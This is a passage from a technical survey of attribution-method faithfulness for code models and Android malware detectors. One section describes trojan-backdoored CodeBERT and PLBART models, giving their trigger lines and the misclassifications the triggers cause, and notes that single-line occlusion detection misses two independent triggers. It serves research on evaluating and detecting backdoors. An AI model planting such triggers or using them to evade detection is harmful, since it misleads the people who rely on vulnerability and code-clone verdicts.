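Wang and colleagues expected the attribution methods to do badly, because key-feature sets and attribution scores define importance differently. In the `addItem` method, for example, Integrated Gradients gives its five highest scores to `List` (0.13), `position` (0.081), `log` (0.073), `mItems` (0.042) and `size` (0.009). Wang and colleagues count all five as misses, even though `mItems` also appears in the key-feature set, `mItems.add()`. The name occurs three times in the method, so the high-scoring `mItems` is presumably a different occurrence.

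The score for `log` is also easier to defend than it looks. Integrated Gradients measures how the output changes as the whole input moves from an empty baseline to its actual value, so it may credit the log statement, which is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. That credit would be useful to an analyst who wants to know what could trigger the prediction.

A method can fail even when it agrees with the reference about which features matter. Under the rule "(A and B) or C", the exact Shapley values are ⅙ each for A and B and ⅔ for C. If HuoYan reports the key-feature set {A, C} instead of {B, C}, and the ranking happens to put B ahead of A, the top two features don't cover the set. The scoring is also all or nothing, so a ranking with seven of eight key tokens at the top and the eighth at the bottom scores no better than one with all eight at the bottom.

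Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have measured faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One is to check that the scores add up to the change in the output, a test that Integrated Gradients passes by definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a more useful approach, defining faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on the altered states that the interventions produce. HuoYan deletes code, whereas Integrated Gradients scales the vectors that represent it, so by this definition an attribution could be faithful to one kind of change but not the other.

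A low score in Wang and colleagues' test therefore shows that the top of a method's ranking is a poor guide to the key-feature set, but not that the method is wrong about the model in every sense. The result at 90% is harder to explain, because differences of definition might account for a key token ranking below other useful tokens, but not below nearly all tokens. The abstract in SPLASH's programme also reports that people identified faulty models far more accurately with WheaCha's explanations than with those from Integrated Gradients or SHAP. This favours key-feature sets for identifying faulty models, but it is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

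### Detectors with known weights

A linear detector avoids the argument about the answer key, because anyone can read its weights. Its output is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where b is a constant and w_i is the weight of feature i. The gradient is w_i everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives feature i exactly w_i(x_i − x′_i). If the detector passes this sum through a sigmoid to produce a probability, every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Interventional SHAP uses the feature's average value in place of the baseline.

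Even for a linear detector, the correct score depends on what "absent" means. Integrated Gradients with an empty app as its baseline gives Drebin's LAUNCHER filter its full weight. Interventional SHAP gives it only about 4–6% of that weight, because nearly every app has the filter, so having it differs little from the average. The formulas guarantee that both scores are correct, so a test on a linear detector mostly checks whether the method is implemented properly.

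A linear classifier's weights describe it exactly, but they can still be a poor guide to a language model that supplies its inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied attribution to small classifiers that take internal features of a language model as input. The study compared the scores of 116 features with the measured effects of changing them inside the language model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients had identical results for the linear classifier, as expected from the algebra. Their scores correlated at 0.256 with the size of the effects and had essentially no correlation with their direction. The classifier's weights correlated better with direction, at 0.410.

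### Networks built by hand

A neural network offers a harder test than a linear detector, if researchers know which features the network uses. Training it on artificial data in which only certain features carry information isn't enough to establish this, because the network may use only some of those features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. If attribution methods were scored on whether they highlighted all the informative objects, a method that correctly ignored the centre would lose points.

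Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network looks at an image with coloured patches on a plain background and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. To recognise a colour with the red, green and blue values R, G and B, it computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr)$$

Each I is 1 if the pixel's value matches and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 only if all three values match, so this is an "and" rule. Later layers count the matching pixels. By design, every pixel in a patch affects the output equally, and the background has no effect. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained image classifier.

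Each attribution was scored by its F1, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant pixels it recovers. A method passed if its F1 was at least 0.5. For several methods, the result depended on a setting.

| Method | Passes with | Fails with |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | The image's real background colour as baseline | Black as baseline |
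| Occlusion, which covers parts of the image | The real background colour as baseline | Black as baseline |
| LIME | Pixels grouped by the segmentation tool SAM | Pixels grouped by Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Signs ignored | Positive and negative scores judged separately |

The real background was a very dark grey, with a value of 20 for each of the three colours, so the black baseline was only slightly wrong. The error still affects Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. Background pixels can get credit with a black baseline, which would be impossible if the baseline matched them.

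For code2vec, Wang and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline for every token. This is the usual choice but, like the black pixel, it has no guaranteed meaning to the network. The baseline may therefore explain part of the poor result for Integrated Gradients. Repeating their comparison with several baselines would show how much.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check deletion tests. They ranked the attribution methods by F1 and compared this ranking with those from three tests that alter the image. They then repeated the comparison on a version of the network that responds unpredictably to any colour it was not designed to handle, as a trained network might to unfamiliar input.

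| Test | Rank correlation, predictable network | Rank correlation, unpredictable network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The correct answer is the same in both columns, so the drop from the first to the second is direct evidence for the off-distribution objection. The first column also shows that insertion and deletion rank the methods quite differently from the known answer, even when unfamiliar input is not a problem.

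### Triggers planted in code models

Researchers can train an ordinary code model to react to a feature they choose. They insert a harmless line into some of the training programs and change those programs' labels. If the model learns to associate the line with the new label, the line becomes a trigger. This kind of tampering is called a backdoor or trojan.

*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023) gives two examples. In the first, a tampered version of CodeBERT classifies a vulnerable C function from the hardware emulator QEMU as safe when the function contains the trigger `int capacity = 5333;`, a line that does nothing. Without that line, the model correctly classifies the function as vulnerable. In the second, a tampered version of PLBART that checks whether two pieces of code do the same job classifies two Java methods for cryptographic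 hashing as a match unless one of them contains `int zoom_ratio;`.

Removing the trigger changes the prediction, so the model must depend on that line. This is better evidence than knowing how the training data were made, because it confirms what the model learned. But it doesn't show which part of the line the model uses. The model may react to the number 5333, the name `capacity`, or the whole statement. An attribution that highlights only the number could be right, but a test that requires every token in the line would give it a lower score. Replacing a word with an unknown one, as HuoYan does, could show which tokens matter.

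These experiments come from computer security, where the aim is to find the trigger rather than to grade explanations. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) describes the detection tool OSeql as removing one line at a time and looking for an outlier among the model's scores. This is a simple attribution method suited to a single trigger. If an attacker inserted two triggers and either alone could activate the backdoor, removing one line at a time would find neither, as with the "A or B" detector.

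*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests whether attribution methods identify planted triggers, though not in code models. The same approach would work for vulnerability detectors, and the tampered CodeBERT and PLBART models show that planting triggers in code models is practical. A good result would show only that a method can find one strong, artificial clue, whereas ordinary predictions may depend on many weak ones.

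### Inputs known to be irrelevant

Researchers can also test attribution methods on features that a model does not use. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses text in which neither the words nor their positions carry any information about the class. If an attribution method still gives certain words or positions higher scores, the method itself is probably the cause.

For large language models that write or describe code, the closest equivalent is a test by Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. Their method, FeatureSHAP, calculates Shapley values for meaningful parts of a prompt instead of single tokens. It has three steps:

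1. Split the input into features. For code generation, GPT-4.1-mini divides the written task into short passages. For code summarisation, a parser separates the method's declaration from its top-level statements.
2. Remove different combinations of these features and run the model on what remains.
3. Measure how similar each new output is to the original one, and calculate each feature's share of the credit. The shares add up to 1.

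In one example, GPT-4.1-nano summarised a Python method that creates a computing instance and waits for the operation to finish. FeatureSHAP assigned 45.5% of the credit to the method's declaration and none to a line that stores the operation's name.

To test the method, Vitale and colleagues added one irrelevant feature to each prompt. In one version, this was a nonsense sentence, such as a claim about zebras navigating caves by sonar. In the other, it was a feature from a different task in the same benchmark, which is harder to recognise as irrelevant. They kept only prompts where the addition left the model's output exactly the same. The "noise score" is the share of credit the method gives the added feature, and it should be close to 0.

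They ran the test on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and on GPT-4.1-nano, with 1,140 code-generation tasks from BigCodeBench and 846 Python methods from CodeSearchNet. The journal version, published in August (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), adds a comparison with TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores single tokens. In the nonsense test, FeatureSHAP's average noise score was 0.010–0.049, compared with 0.041–0.102 for TokenSHAP and 0.161–0.194 for random scores. The table gives the averages for the harder test.

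| Task and model | Prompts | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen 3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Generation, Qwen 7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Generation, Qwen 32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarisation, Qwen 3B | 119 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
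| Summarisation, Qwen 7B | 186 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.180 |
| Summarisation, Qwen 32B | 143 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Summarisation, GPT-4.1-nano | 148 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's median score for the irrelevant feature was 0 in every case. It clearly outperformed TokenSHAP and random scores.

Vitale and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini the prompt and the output and asked it to guess how much each feature had contributed. It never ran the model being explained on an altered prompt, yet its average in the table was lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight cases. In tests on the individual prompts, FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six cases, and there was no significant difference in the other two. But GPT-5-mini came close by picking out the feature that looked out of place, as Vitale and colleagues point out. A plausible guess can therefore do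 well on this test without any evidence about what the model used.

### Are the low noise scores built in?

Another problem is that the filter shows only that the added feature has no effect when the rest of the prompt is present, while a Shapley value also counts the feature's effect when other parts are missing. Suppose a prompt has one real instruction and one irrelevant one. Whenever the real instruction is present, the output is identical to the original, so its similarity is 1. The similarity is 0.3 with only the irrelevant instruction and 0.2 with an empty prompt. The irrelevant instruction's exact Shapley value is therefore ½(0.3 − 0.2) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.05. The test would treat this correct value as a small error.

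How often this happens depends on which feature combinations Vitale and colleagues ran, and their description is unclear. They excluded prompts with more than 12 features so that they could calculate exact Shapley values, which require every combination. But they also report a sampling ratio of 0, meaning that they used "only the essential feature combinations". If those are the prompts with one feature missing, the low scores follow largely from the filter, because removing the added feature restores the original prompt, and the filter kept only cases where this leaves the output unchanged. The averages are above 0, so something else must also affect them, perhaps extra combinations or small variations between runs.

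In the harder test with GPT-4.1-nano, the filter kept only 54 of the 1,140 code-generation tasks (4.7%), those where an extra instruction left the output identical. FeatureSHAP may not work equally well on the others.

Even a perfect noise score would not show that an explainer finds the features the model uses. An explainer that always gave all the credit to the function's declaration would score a perfect 0 on every prompt, however wrong it was about the remaining features. Vitale and colleagues accept that a low score for irrelevant features is necessary but not sufficient. They also surveyed 37 people, nearly half of them PhD students, on whether the highlighted parts were the most important ones. The median rating was 4 out of 5, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible to people. In the 2025 version of the paper, they warn that correlated parts of a program can distort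 the scores and that the explanations may not match the model's internal decision process.

### From built cases to ordinary models

A failure on a built model is more informative than a success. Attribution methods are usually claimed to work on a whole class of models, so one clear failure within that class refutes the claim. Passing the test does not prove it, as Zhang and colleagues note. Their hand-built network is also only a rough approximation of a trained one, and they did not test transformers.

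Some of their findings should carry over to other models because the attribution method itself causes them. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the baseline in every model, so a bad baseline can always give credit to the wrong features. The size of the error and the best choice of baseline may differ between models.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested this directly in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They trained a small network to recognise correctly nested strings of round and square brackets, a task that resembles parsing code. The incorrect strings differed from correct ones by a single bracket, and the network classified every training and test string correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema infer that it must have learned the nesting rule, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than setting the weights by hand would provide.

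Jumelet and Zuidema then tested methods that score pairs of features, which could in principle separate "A and B" from "A or B". The methods included removing both features together and a version of the Shapley value for pairs. A good method should score each bracket's interaction with its matching bracket highest. The measure is 1 if a method always does this and about 0.5 if its scores are random. They repeated the test on RoBERTa, trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, using grammatical links between words as the reference.

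| Replacement for a missing feature | Brackets, pair removal | Brackets, Shapley for pairs | RoBERTa, pair removal | RoBERTa, Shapley for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | 0.684 | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.746 |
| Independent random draws | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.518 | 0.714 |
| Draws that fit the remaining features | 0.956 | 0.989 | – | – |
| The other type of bracket | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | – |

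In the bracket experiment, the zero vector was the worst replacement for both methods, and swapping the bracket type gave a perfect result. On RoBERTa, however, the zero vector did better than independent draws, so a replacement chosen from the bracket results would have been a poor choice for the language model. Swapping the bracket type also has no obvious equivalent in English, and an equivalent would be just as hard to find for an API call or a permission.

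Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem". They say another possible explanation is that RoBERTa may use grammatical links less than they assumed. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what RoBERTa uses, which is not known for an ordinary model.

The constructed test cases also leave out the redundant clues found in real programs. Every relevant pixel in AttributionLab affects the output by itself, and in the two trojan examples, removing one line is enough to restore the correct prediction. A more realistic test would train two versions of an ordinary detector with two planted triggers. In one version, either trigger would be enough to change the prediction, and in the other, both would be needed. Researchers could confirm each rule by removing the triggers separately and together, then check whether an attribution method highlights both. These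 versions would share the architecture and most of the training data of the detector researchers care about, but they would still be different models from the one in use.

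## Do the top-k features match known malicious behaviour?

Planted triggers provide a known correct answer only for models that researchers have altered. For ordinary malware detectors, researchers can instead compare explanations with security analysts' published accounts of what a malware family does. If a family is known to send text messages to premium-rate numbers, an explanation that highlights the permission SEND_SMS looks right, and one that highlights a function for drawing buttons looks wrong.

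The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose apps from a malware family that analysts have described in a report.
2. Run the detector and the attribution method on each app, and list the top-k features.
3. Translate each feature into a behaviour, for example READ_CONTACTS into "collects contacts".
4. Break the analysts' report into separate behaviours.
5. Count the behaviours that appear in both lists, and those that appear in only one.

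This count measures plausibility, because it compares the explanation with experts' reasons. It is evidence of faithfulness only if several assumptions hold. The report must list everything malicious that the app does, people must agree on which behaviour each feature stands for, and k must suit the number of behaviours. Most importantly, the detector must have learned to recognise malicious behaviour rather than something else that happens to separate its malware from its benign apps. The main studies, which date from 2017 to 2022 and cover linear detectors, random forests and small neural networks, cast doubt on all of these assumptions.

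### Drebin's weights and CASANDRA's graphs

Drebin's original detector is easy to explain because it is linear. For each app, Drebin reports the features that are present and have the largest absolute weights. Melis and colleagues extended this to malware families by averaging the relevance scores over each family's apps. The averages reflected how each family communicates, for example by SMS or over the web, and what information it steals. They note that averaging can also hide a feature that matters greatly in only a few apps.

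Their results for the SMSWatcher app show how a match can mislead. A random forest trained on the same data also ranks SEND_SMS first, with two features for receiving messages third and fourth. Three of its top four features therefore match an SMS-based attack, but the forest classifies the app as benign. One of the three, the permission RECEIVE_SMS, has a score of −8.02%, so it counts towards the wrong verdict. (These scores come from a second model that imitates the forest and agrees with it on more than 99% of test apps.) A fair count must consider the sign of each score and whether the detector caught the malware.

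*Context-aware, Adaptive and Scalable Android Malware Detection through Online Learning* (Narayanan, Chandramohan and colleagues, 2017) compares Drebin's explanations with those of the paper's own detector, CASANDRA. CASANDRA's features are small pieces of a graph of an app's calls to sensitive functions, and each piece records whether the calls happen with the user's knowledge. For example, the Geinimi malware and the Yahoo Weather app both read the phone's location and send it to a server. Geinimi does this after a background event such as an incoming call, whereas Yahoo Weather does it only after the user opens the app. Unlike Drebin's features, CASANDRA's can express this difference.

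Narayanan and colleagues averaged each feature's contribution over the apps in each of three malware families (FakeInstaller, DroidKungFu and GingerMaster) and listed the top five features per family for both detectors, Drebin and CASANDRA. For FakeInstaller, which secretly sends premium-rate messages, Drebin's list includes SEND_SMS, while CASANDRA's includes SMS functions that run mostly without the user's knowledge and the alarm function that starts them in the background. The researchers consider CASANDRA's explanations closer to the real behaviour in all three families.

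The researchers judged the matches themselves and gave no counts, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement. It also compares the detectors rather than the explanations. Both detectors are linear, so their weights describe them accurately, and Drebin's explanations are less informative because its features carry less information. The researchers left out a third detector, CSBD, because its top feature for FakeInstaller was a code signature that nobody could translate into a behaviour. CSBD may well have relied on that signature, but it cannot count as a match in a comparison with known behaviours.

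Another experiment gives better evidence that CASANDRA's weights are tied to these families. CASANDRA keeps learning as new apps arrive, so Narayanan and colleagues could follow the weights of ten features over 44 months. The weight of a feature typical of the ADRD family rose rapidly from October to December 2010, when ADRD was at its peak. The weights of features shared by DroidKungFu and GingerMaster rose once DroidKungFu appeared in mid-2011. However, the researchers chose the ten features for explaining these families' behaviour well, so the experiment doesn't show how typical such features are.

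### XMAL's behaviour descriptions

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?*, turned the comparison into a score. Their detector, XMAL, reads 97 API calls and 61 permissions. An attention layer gives each feature a weight, and a small neural network then classifies the app from the weighted features. The weight of feature j is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\bigl(\sum_k x_k w_{kj}\bigr)}{\sum_l \exp\bigl(\sum_k x_k w_{kl}\bigr)}$$

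where x_k is 1 if the app has feature k and 0 otherwise, and the w values are learned. A feature's weight therefore depends on which other features the app has.

XMAL discards features the app lacks and keeps the six with the highest weights. It looks up a short phrase for each one, merges similar phrases and arranges them into a sentence. For an app from the Adrd family, the six features include READ_PHONE_STATE, RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED and a function that opens an internet connection. The resulting sentence states that the app launches when the phone starts, collects information and sends it to a remote server over the internet.

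Wu and colleagues trained and tested XMAL on 15,570 malicious and 20,120 benign apps, and it reached 98.35% accuracy. They evaluated its descriptions on 170 malicious apps: ten from each of 16 families in Drebin's dataset, and ten from China's National Internet Emergency Center. The answer key came from reports by Symantec, Microsoft and the centre's own analysts. The researchers split each description and each report into basic "concepts" and calculated

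$$\text{score} = \frac{2m}{2m + e + r}$$

where m is the number of concepts in both texts, e the number only in XMAL's description, and r the number only in the report. This is the usual F1 score. In the Adrd example, XMAL found five of the six concepts and added none, so its score was 10/11, or 0.91.

The average score across all apps was 0.80. Three families and the centre's ten apps scored above 0.9, but SMSreg scored 0.58 and FakeInstaller only 0.33.

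Wu and colleagues also ran an online survey because they worried that their own judgement might be biased. They recruited 33 people, about 60% of them from industry, and kept 30 responses after excluding anyone who finished in under five minutes. Seventeen participants had more than a year's experience of classifying Android malware. Each person compared 16 descriptions, one per malware family, with the experts' accounts and rated each match from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.7, between "acceptable" and "good".

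The survey is reasonable evidence that the descriptions resemble the reports. But the participants compared two texts, and their ratings would have been the same if the six features had come from somewhere other than the detector. Wu and colleagues argue that XMAL's weights don't need to be checked against the model because they are part of it, unlike the weights of a separate model that approximates it. But the weights have no sign, and the network that follows can use a heavily weighted feature in either direction, so a large weight doesn't show whether the feature counted towards "malware" or "benign". Removing the six features and running XMAL again would have tested more directly whether it relied on them.

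### How the choice of k, the mapping and the answer key affect the score

The researchers chose k = 6 by trying every value from 1 to 10 on 50 apps with expert reports and keeping the one with the best average score. The table gives seven of the results.

| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Adding a seventh feature lowered the average from 0.92 to 0.72, although the detector and its attention weights did not change. The best k depends on how many behaviours the reports mention. Most FakeInstaller and SMSreg apps have at most two malicious behaviours, so a list of six features will inevitably include extra ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores to this.

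Some of the extra behaviours were correct, however. XMAL's description of a FakeInstaller app included collecting device information and running in the background, which the experts' report did not mention. The researchers inspected the app by hand and found that it did both. At least part of that family's low score is therefore due to omissions in the experts' report.

The mapping from features to behaviours can also be wrong. The app xunbaikew1 sends all of the user's contacts a message with a download link. XMAL correctly highlighted SEND_SMS, but its description mentioned premium-rate numbers because that phrase is attached to the permission. In a DroidKungFu example, the permission to *read* external storage produced the phrase "download malware to SD card". This is a doubtful translation of the permission, but it counted as a match because the experts reported that the malware downloads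 files.

A good score also means little without a baseline for comparison. According to Wu and colleagues, 13 of the 16 families steal information and send it to a remote server. A fixed sentence saying only this would partly match all 13 families, and no one would need to run a detector to write it. For the Adrd app, the sentence would contain three of the six concepts and no extras, for a score of 6/9, or 0.67. Picking features at random would often produce matches too. If an app has d of the detector's features and m of them relate to behaviours in the report, a random choice of k features contains km/d matches on average. With 30 features, 15 of them relevant, six random picks would include three matches on average. The XMAL study reports neither baseline.

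XMAL had the best average score in a comparison with Drebin and LIME that used six features for each. But these explanations describe three different detectors. The comparison used its own version of Drebin, a linear model with 422 features, while LIME explained a neural network without XMAL's attention layer. XMAL's better agreement with the reports could come from the detector, the explanation method or the choice of features.

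The choice of features clearly affected the result for Drebin. In all five apps the study describes in detail, Drebin's top feature was `Intent.action.MAIN`, which marks an app's main entry point and is not a sign of malice. XMAL could not have highlighted it, because XMAL's inputs are only API calls and permissions. Still, the feature had a large weight in the linear detector, so the explanation was accurate about the model. Nearly every app has this entry point (97.52% of benign apps and 95.88% of malware in Melis and colleagues' data), so interventional SHAP would give it almost no credit, as with the LAUNCHER filter. That would make the explanation look more plausible without any change to the detector.

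### Five explanations of one app

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) applied five explainers to the same detector in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, avoiding the problem of different detectors. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA score features, while Anchor and LORE produce rules. Anchor looks for conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same in nearly all altered copies of the app. LORE fits a decision tree to altered copies and reads a rule from it.

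The researchers combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with each of five malware collections, which contained between 1,260 and 9,133 apps. They described every app by 295 features and mainly explained random forests. The forests separated malware from benign apps and assigned malware to its family.

For one app that a forest classified as malware, the explanations were as follows.

| Explainer | Explanation |
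|---|---|
| LIME | For malware: `getSubscriberId`, BOOT_COMPLETED, `getDeviceId`, READ_SMS. Against: `addView` |
| SHAP | For malware: CHANGE_WIFI_STATE, `getLine1Number`. Against: READ_SMS, SEND_SMS, `getLastKnownLocation` |
| LEMNA | For malware: READ_SMS, SEND_SMS, `setContentView`, `getMetrics`, `sendTextMessage` |
| Anchor | Has `getSubscriberId` and READ_PHONE_STATE, and lacks five other features, including `getMetrics` |
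| LORE | Has `getLine1Number` and `getCid`, and lacks `loadData` and GET_ACCOUNTS |

READ_SMS counts towards malware in LIME's and LEMNA's explanations but against it in SHAP's. These results may be consistent if the app doesn't request READ_SMS. SHAP could then be scoring the permission's absence as evidence of a benign app, while the other two score the effect of having it. An analyst would need to know which of these a score measures before counting it as a match.

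Most of the conditions in Anchor's rules concern features that the app lacks. These are hard to check against malware reports, which do not list functions that a program doesn't call. LEMNA's list also includes `getMetrics`, which the app does not use according to Anchor's rule.

To measure agreement, Fan and colleagues calculated the overlap between two top-k lists, A and B:

$$\text{sim}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

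LORE's four conditions and SHAP's top five features share only `getLine1Number`, so their similarity is 2/9, or 0.22. The average similarity between explainers was below 0.3 on every dataset for every k from 1 to 20. At most one of five completely different lists can closely match an analyst's account, so this low similarity at least shows that the choice of explainer matters a great deal.

### Stability, robustness and effectiveness

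Fan and colleagues had no reliable answer key for individual apps, so they proposed three measures that do not need one.

**Stability** is the average overlap between explanations of the same app from nearly identical models. The researchers trained forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. LIME and SHAP scored around 0.85, while LEMNA averaged below 0.4. For one app, LORE's rule for the 99-tree forest required that the app did not call `sendTextMessage`, and its rule for the 100-tree forest required that it did, so at least one rule was wrong about the app. Low stability is generally harder to interpret, since even similar forests may use somewhat different features.

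**Robustness** is the average overlap between an app's explanation and those of apps in the same predicted family, minus the average overlap with apps in other families. The table gives the results for a collection with 36 families and k = 5.

| Explainer | Overlap within families | Overlap between families | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| SHAP | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 |
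| Anchor | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 |
| LORE | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 |

With LIME, two apps from the same family typically shared more than four of their top five features. SHAP's robustness varied widely, from 0.097 for the youmi family to 0.875 for mobiletx. The measure assumes that a forest recognises all members of a family in the same way. If it recognises some by their SMS functions and others by their web addresses, a faithful explainer would score lower because its feature lists would differ. A method that gave every member of a family the same list, regardless of how the forest worked, would score very well.

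**Effectiveness** is a deletion test in which the researchers flipped the values of the top-k features and recorded how often the predicted label changed. LIME again came first on both tasks. LORE, Anchor, SHAP and LEMNA followed in that order for malware detection, and SHAP, Anchor, LORE and LEMNA for family identification. LIME also beat SHAP and LEMNA in Warnecke and colleagues' deletion tests on an Android detector with Drebin's features, but SHAP came last in those tests.

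Effectiveness is the only one of the three measures that tests faithfulness directly, and the features it identifies do not always match known malicious behaviour. For k = 5, Fan and colleagues flipped LIME's features in order until the label changed and recorded which ones they had flipped. On the smallest malware collection, these included `getSubscriberId`, which reads an identifier from the SIM card, in 71% of malicious apps, and `addView`, an ordinary function for building a screen, in 35.8%. An analyst would reject `addView` as a reason to call an app malware, but the forest may still have depended on it.

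The researchers call `getSubscriberId` "necessary" because the label changed in 71% of cases overall, the same share as above, but that doesn't follow. If LIME always ranked the feature first, it would be in every successful set even if flipping it had no effect and a later feature changed the label. To establish necessity, they would have to flip all the other features in the set and leave this one unchanged.

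### LIME's features and three malware families

LIME had the best results, so Fan and colleagues compared its top features with descriptions of three malware families written by the analysts who had compiled one of the collections.

| Family | Behaviour according to analysts | LIME's features |
|---|---|---|
| fakeinst | Poses as an installer for harmless apps and sends premium-rate SMS | `getOriginatingAddress`, `createFromPdu`, RECEIVE_SMS, SEND_SMS, INSTALL_PACKAGES |
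| svpeng | Banking trojan and ransomware that locks the device with a system window | SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, READ_CONTACTS, `getRunningTasks` |
| slembunk | Checks every four seconds for a banking app, covers it with a phishing window, and forwards calls and SMS | RECEIVE_SMS, CALL_PHONE, `onStartCommand`, `getMessageBody`, SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW |

They conclude that LIME captures the essential malicious behaviours well. The table supports this only if features are matched to behaviours loosely. For fakeinst, SEND_SMS and INSTALL_PACKAGES fit the description, but the other three features concern *incoming* messages, which the description does not mention. A strict reading therefore gives two matches out of five, while counting anything related to SMS gives four or five. For svpeng, only SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW clearly matches. `getRunningTasks` is also listed under svpeng, but it would suit slembunk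 better, since slembunk monitors which app is running.

The table covers only three of the collection's 71 families and lists only LIME's features, so it cannot show that LIME finds malicious behaviour better than the other explainers. Matches are also likely because all 295 features came from FeatureSmith, which collects features from scientific papers and links them to the behaviours described there. For example, it links `getSimOperatorName` to leaking private information to a web server. Even a random selection from this list would contain many features that an expert could connect with malware.

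### Malware, or just old apps?

Even a perfect match would not show that a detector had learned malicious behaviour. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) asked why so many Android detectors have reported accuracies near 99%, and suspected that the datasets were partly responsible. Researchers often reuse old malware collections but download fresh benign apps, so a detector can do well by telling old apps from new ones.

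To test this, they collected 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps from 2010 to 2020. They rebuilt Drebin, XMAL and the classifiers from Fan and colleagues' study, then trained them on equal numbers of malicious and benign apps from different periods. These are Drebin's results in ten-fold cross-validation:

| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
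| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

The detector was most accurate when the malware and benign apps differed in age. When Liu and colleagues swapped the ages, a Drebin model trained on new malware and old benign apps was only 9.7% accurate on old malware and new benign apps, and accuracy in the opposite direction was 14.2%. Changes in malware over the years could explain a fall towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing on a balanced test, but could hardly explain results this far below it. These results suggest that the detectors were treating age as the main evidence, so they were wrong most of the time once the ages were swapped.

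The explanations support this. The table gives the average contribution of four features to Drebin's malware predictions, and a positive number counts towards malware.

| Feature | Change to Android | New malware, old benign apps | Old malware, new benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| `getDeviceId` | Discouraged from 2017 | −0.03 | 0.44 |
| `HttpPost` | Removed in 2015 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | Added in 2012 | 1.13 | −0.18 |
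| Google's `AdActivity` | Added in 2013 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

`getDeviceId` reads the phone's unique identifier, and many malware reports mention the theft of such identifiers. When the malware is older than the benign apps, the call counts towards "malicious", so an analyst would treat it as a match. But when the malware is newer, the call counts towards "benign". The function reads the same identifier in both cases, so its contribution towards "malicious" must depend largely on newer apps rarely calling it.

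Liu and colleagues also counted how often features that Android had added or removed appeared in the top ten. When the malware was new and the benign apps were old, 93% of the malware had an added feature in its top ten, compared with 10% of the benign apps. The figures for removed features are less useful, because these features appeared in the top ten for 84% of malware when it was older than the benign apps, but for 90% when both groups dated from 2018–2020. A detector may use a function because of what it does, even if Android has since removed it, so finding a removed function in an explanation does not prove that the detector is using age.

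XMAL and the classifiers explained by LIME were also at least 98% accurate when old malware was paired with new benign apps. In another experiment with malware from 2010, performance tended to rise as the benign apps became newer, whether malware made up most of the data or a fifth of it. XMAL uses far fewer features than Drebin, but this did not solve the problem.

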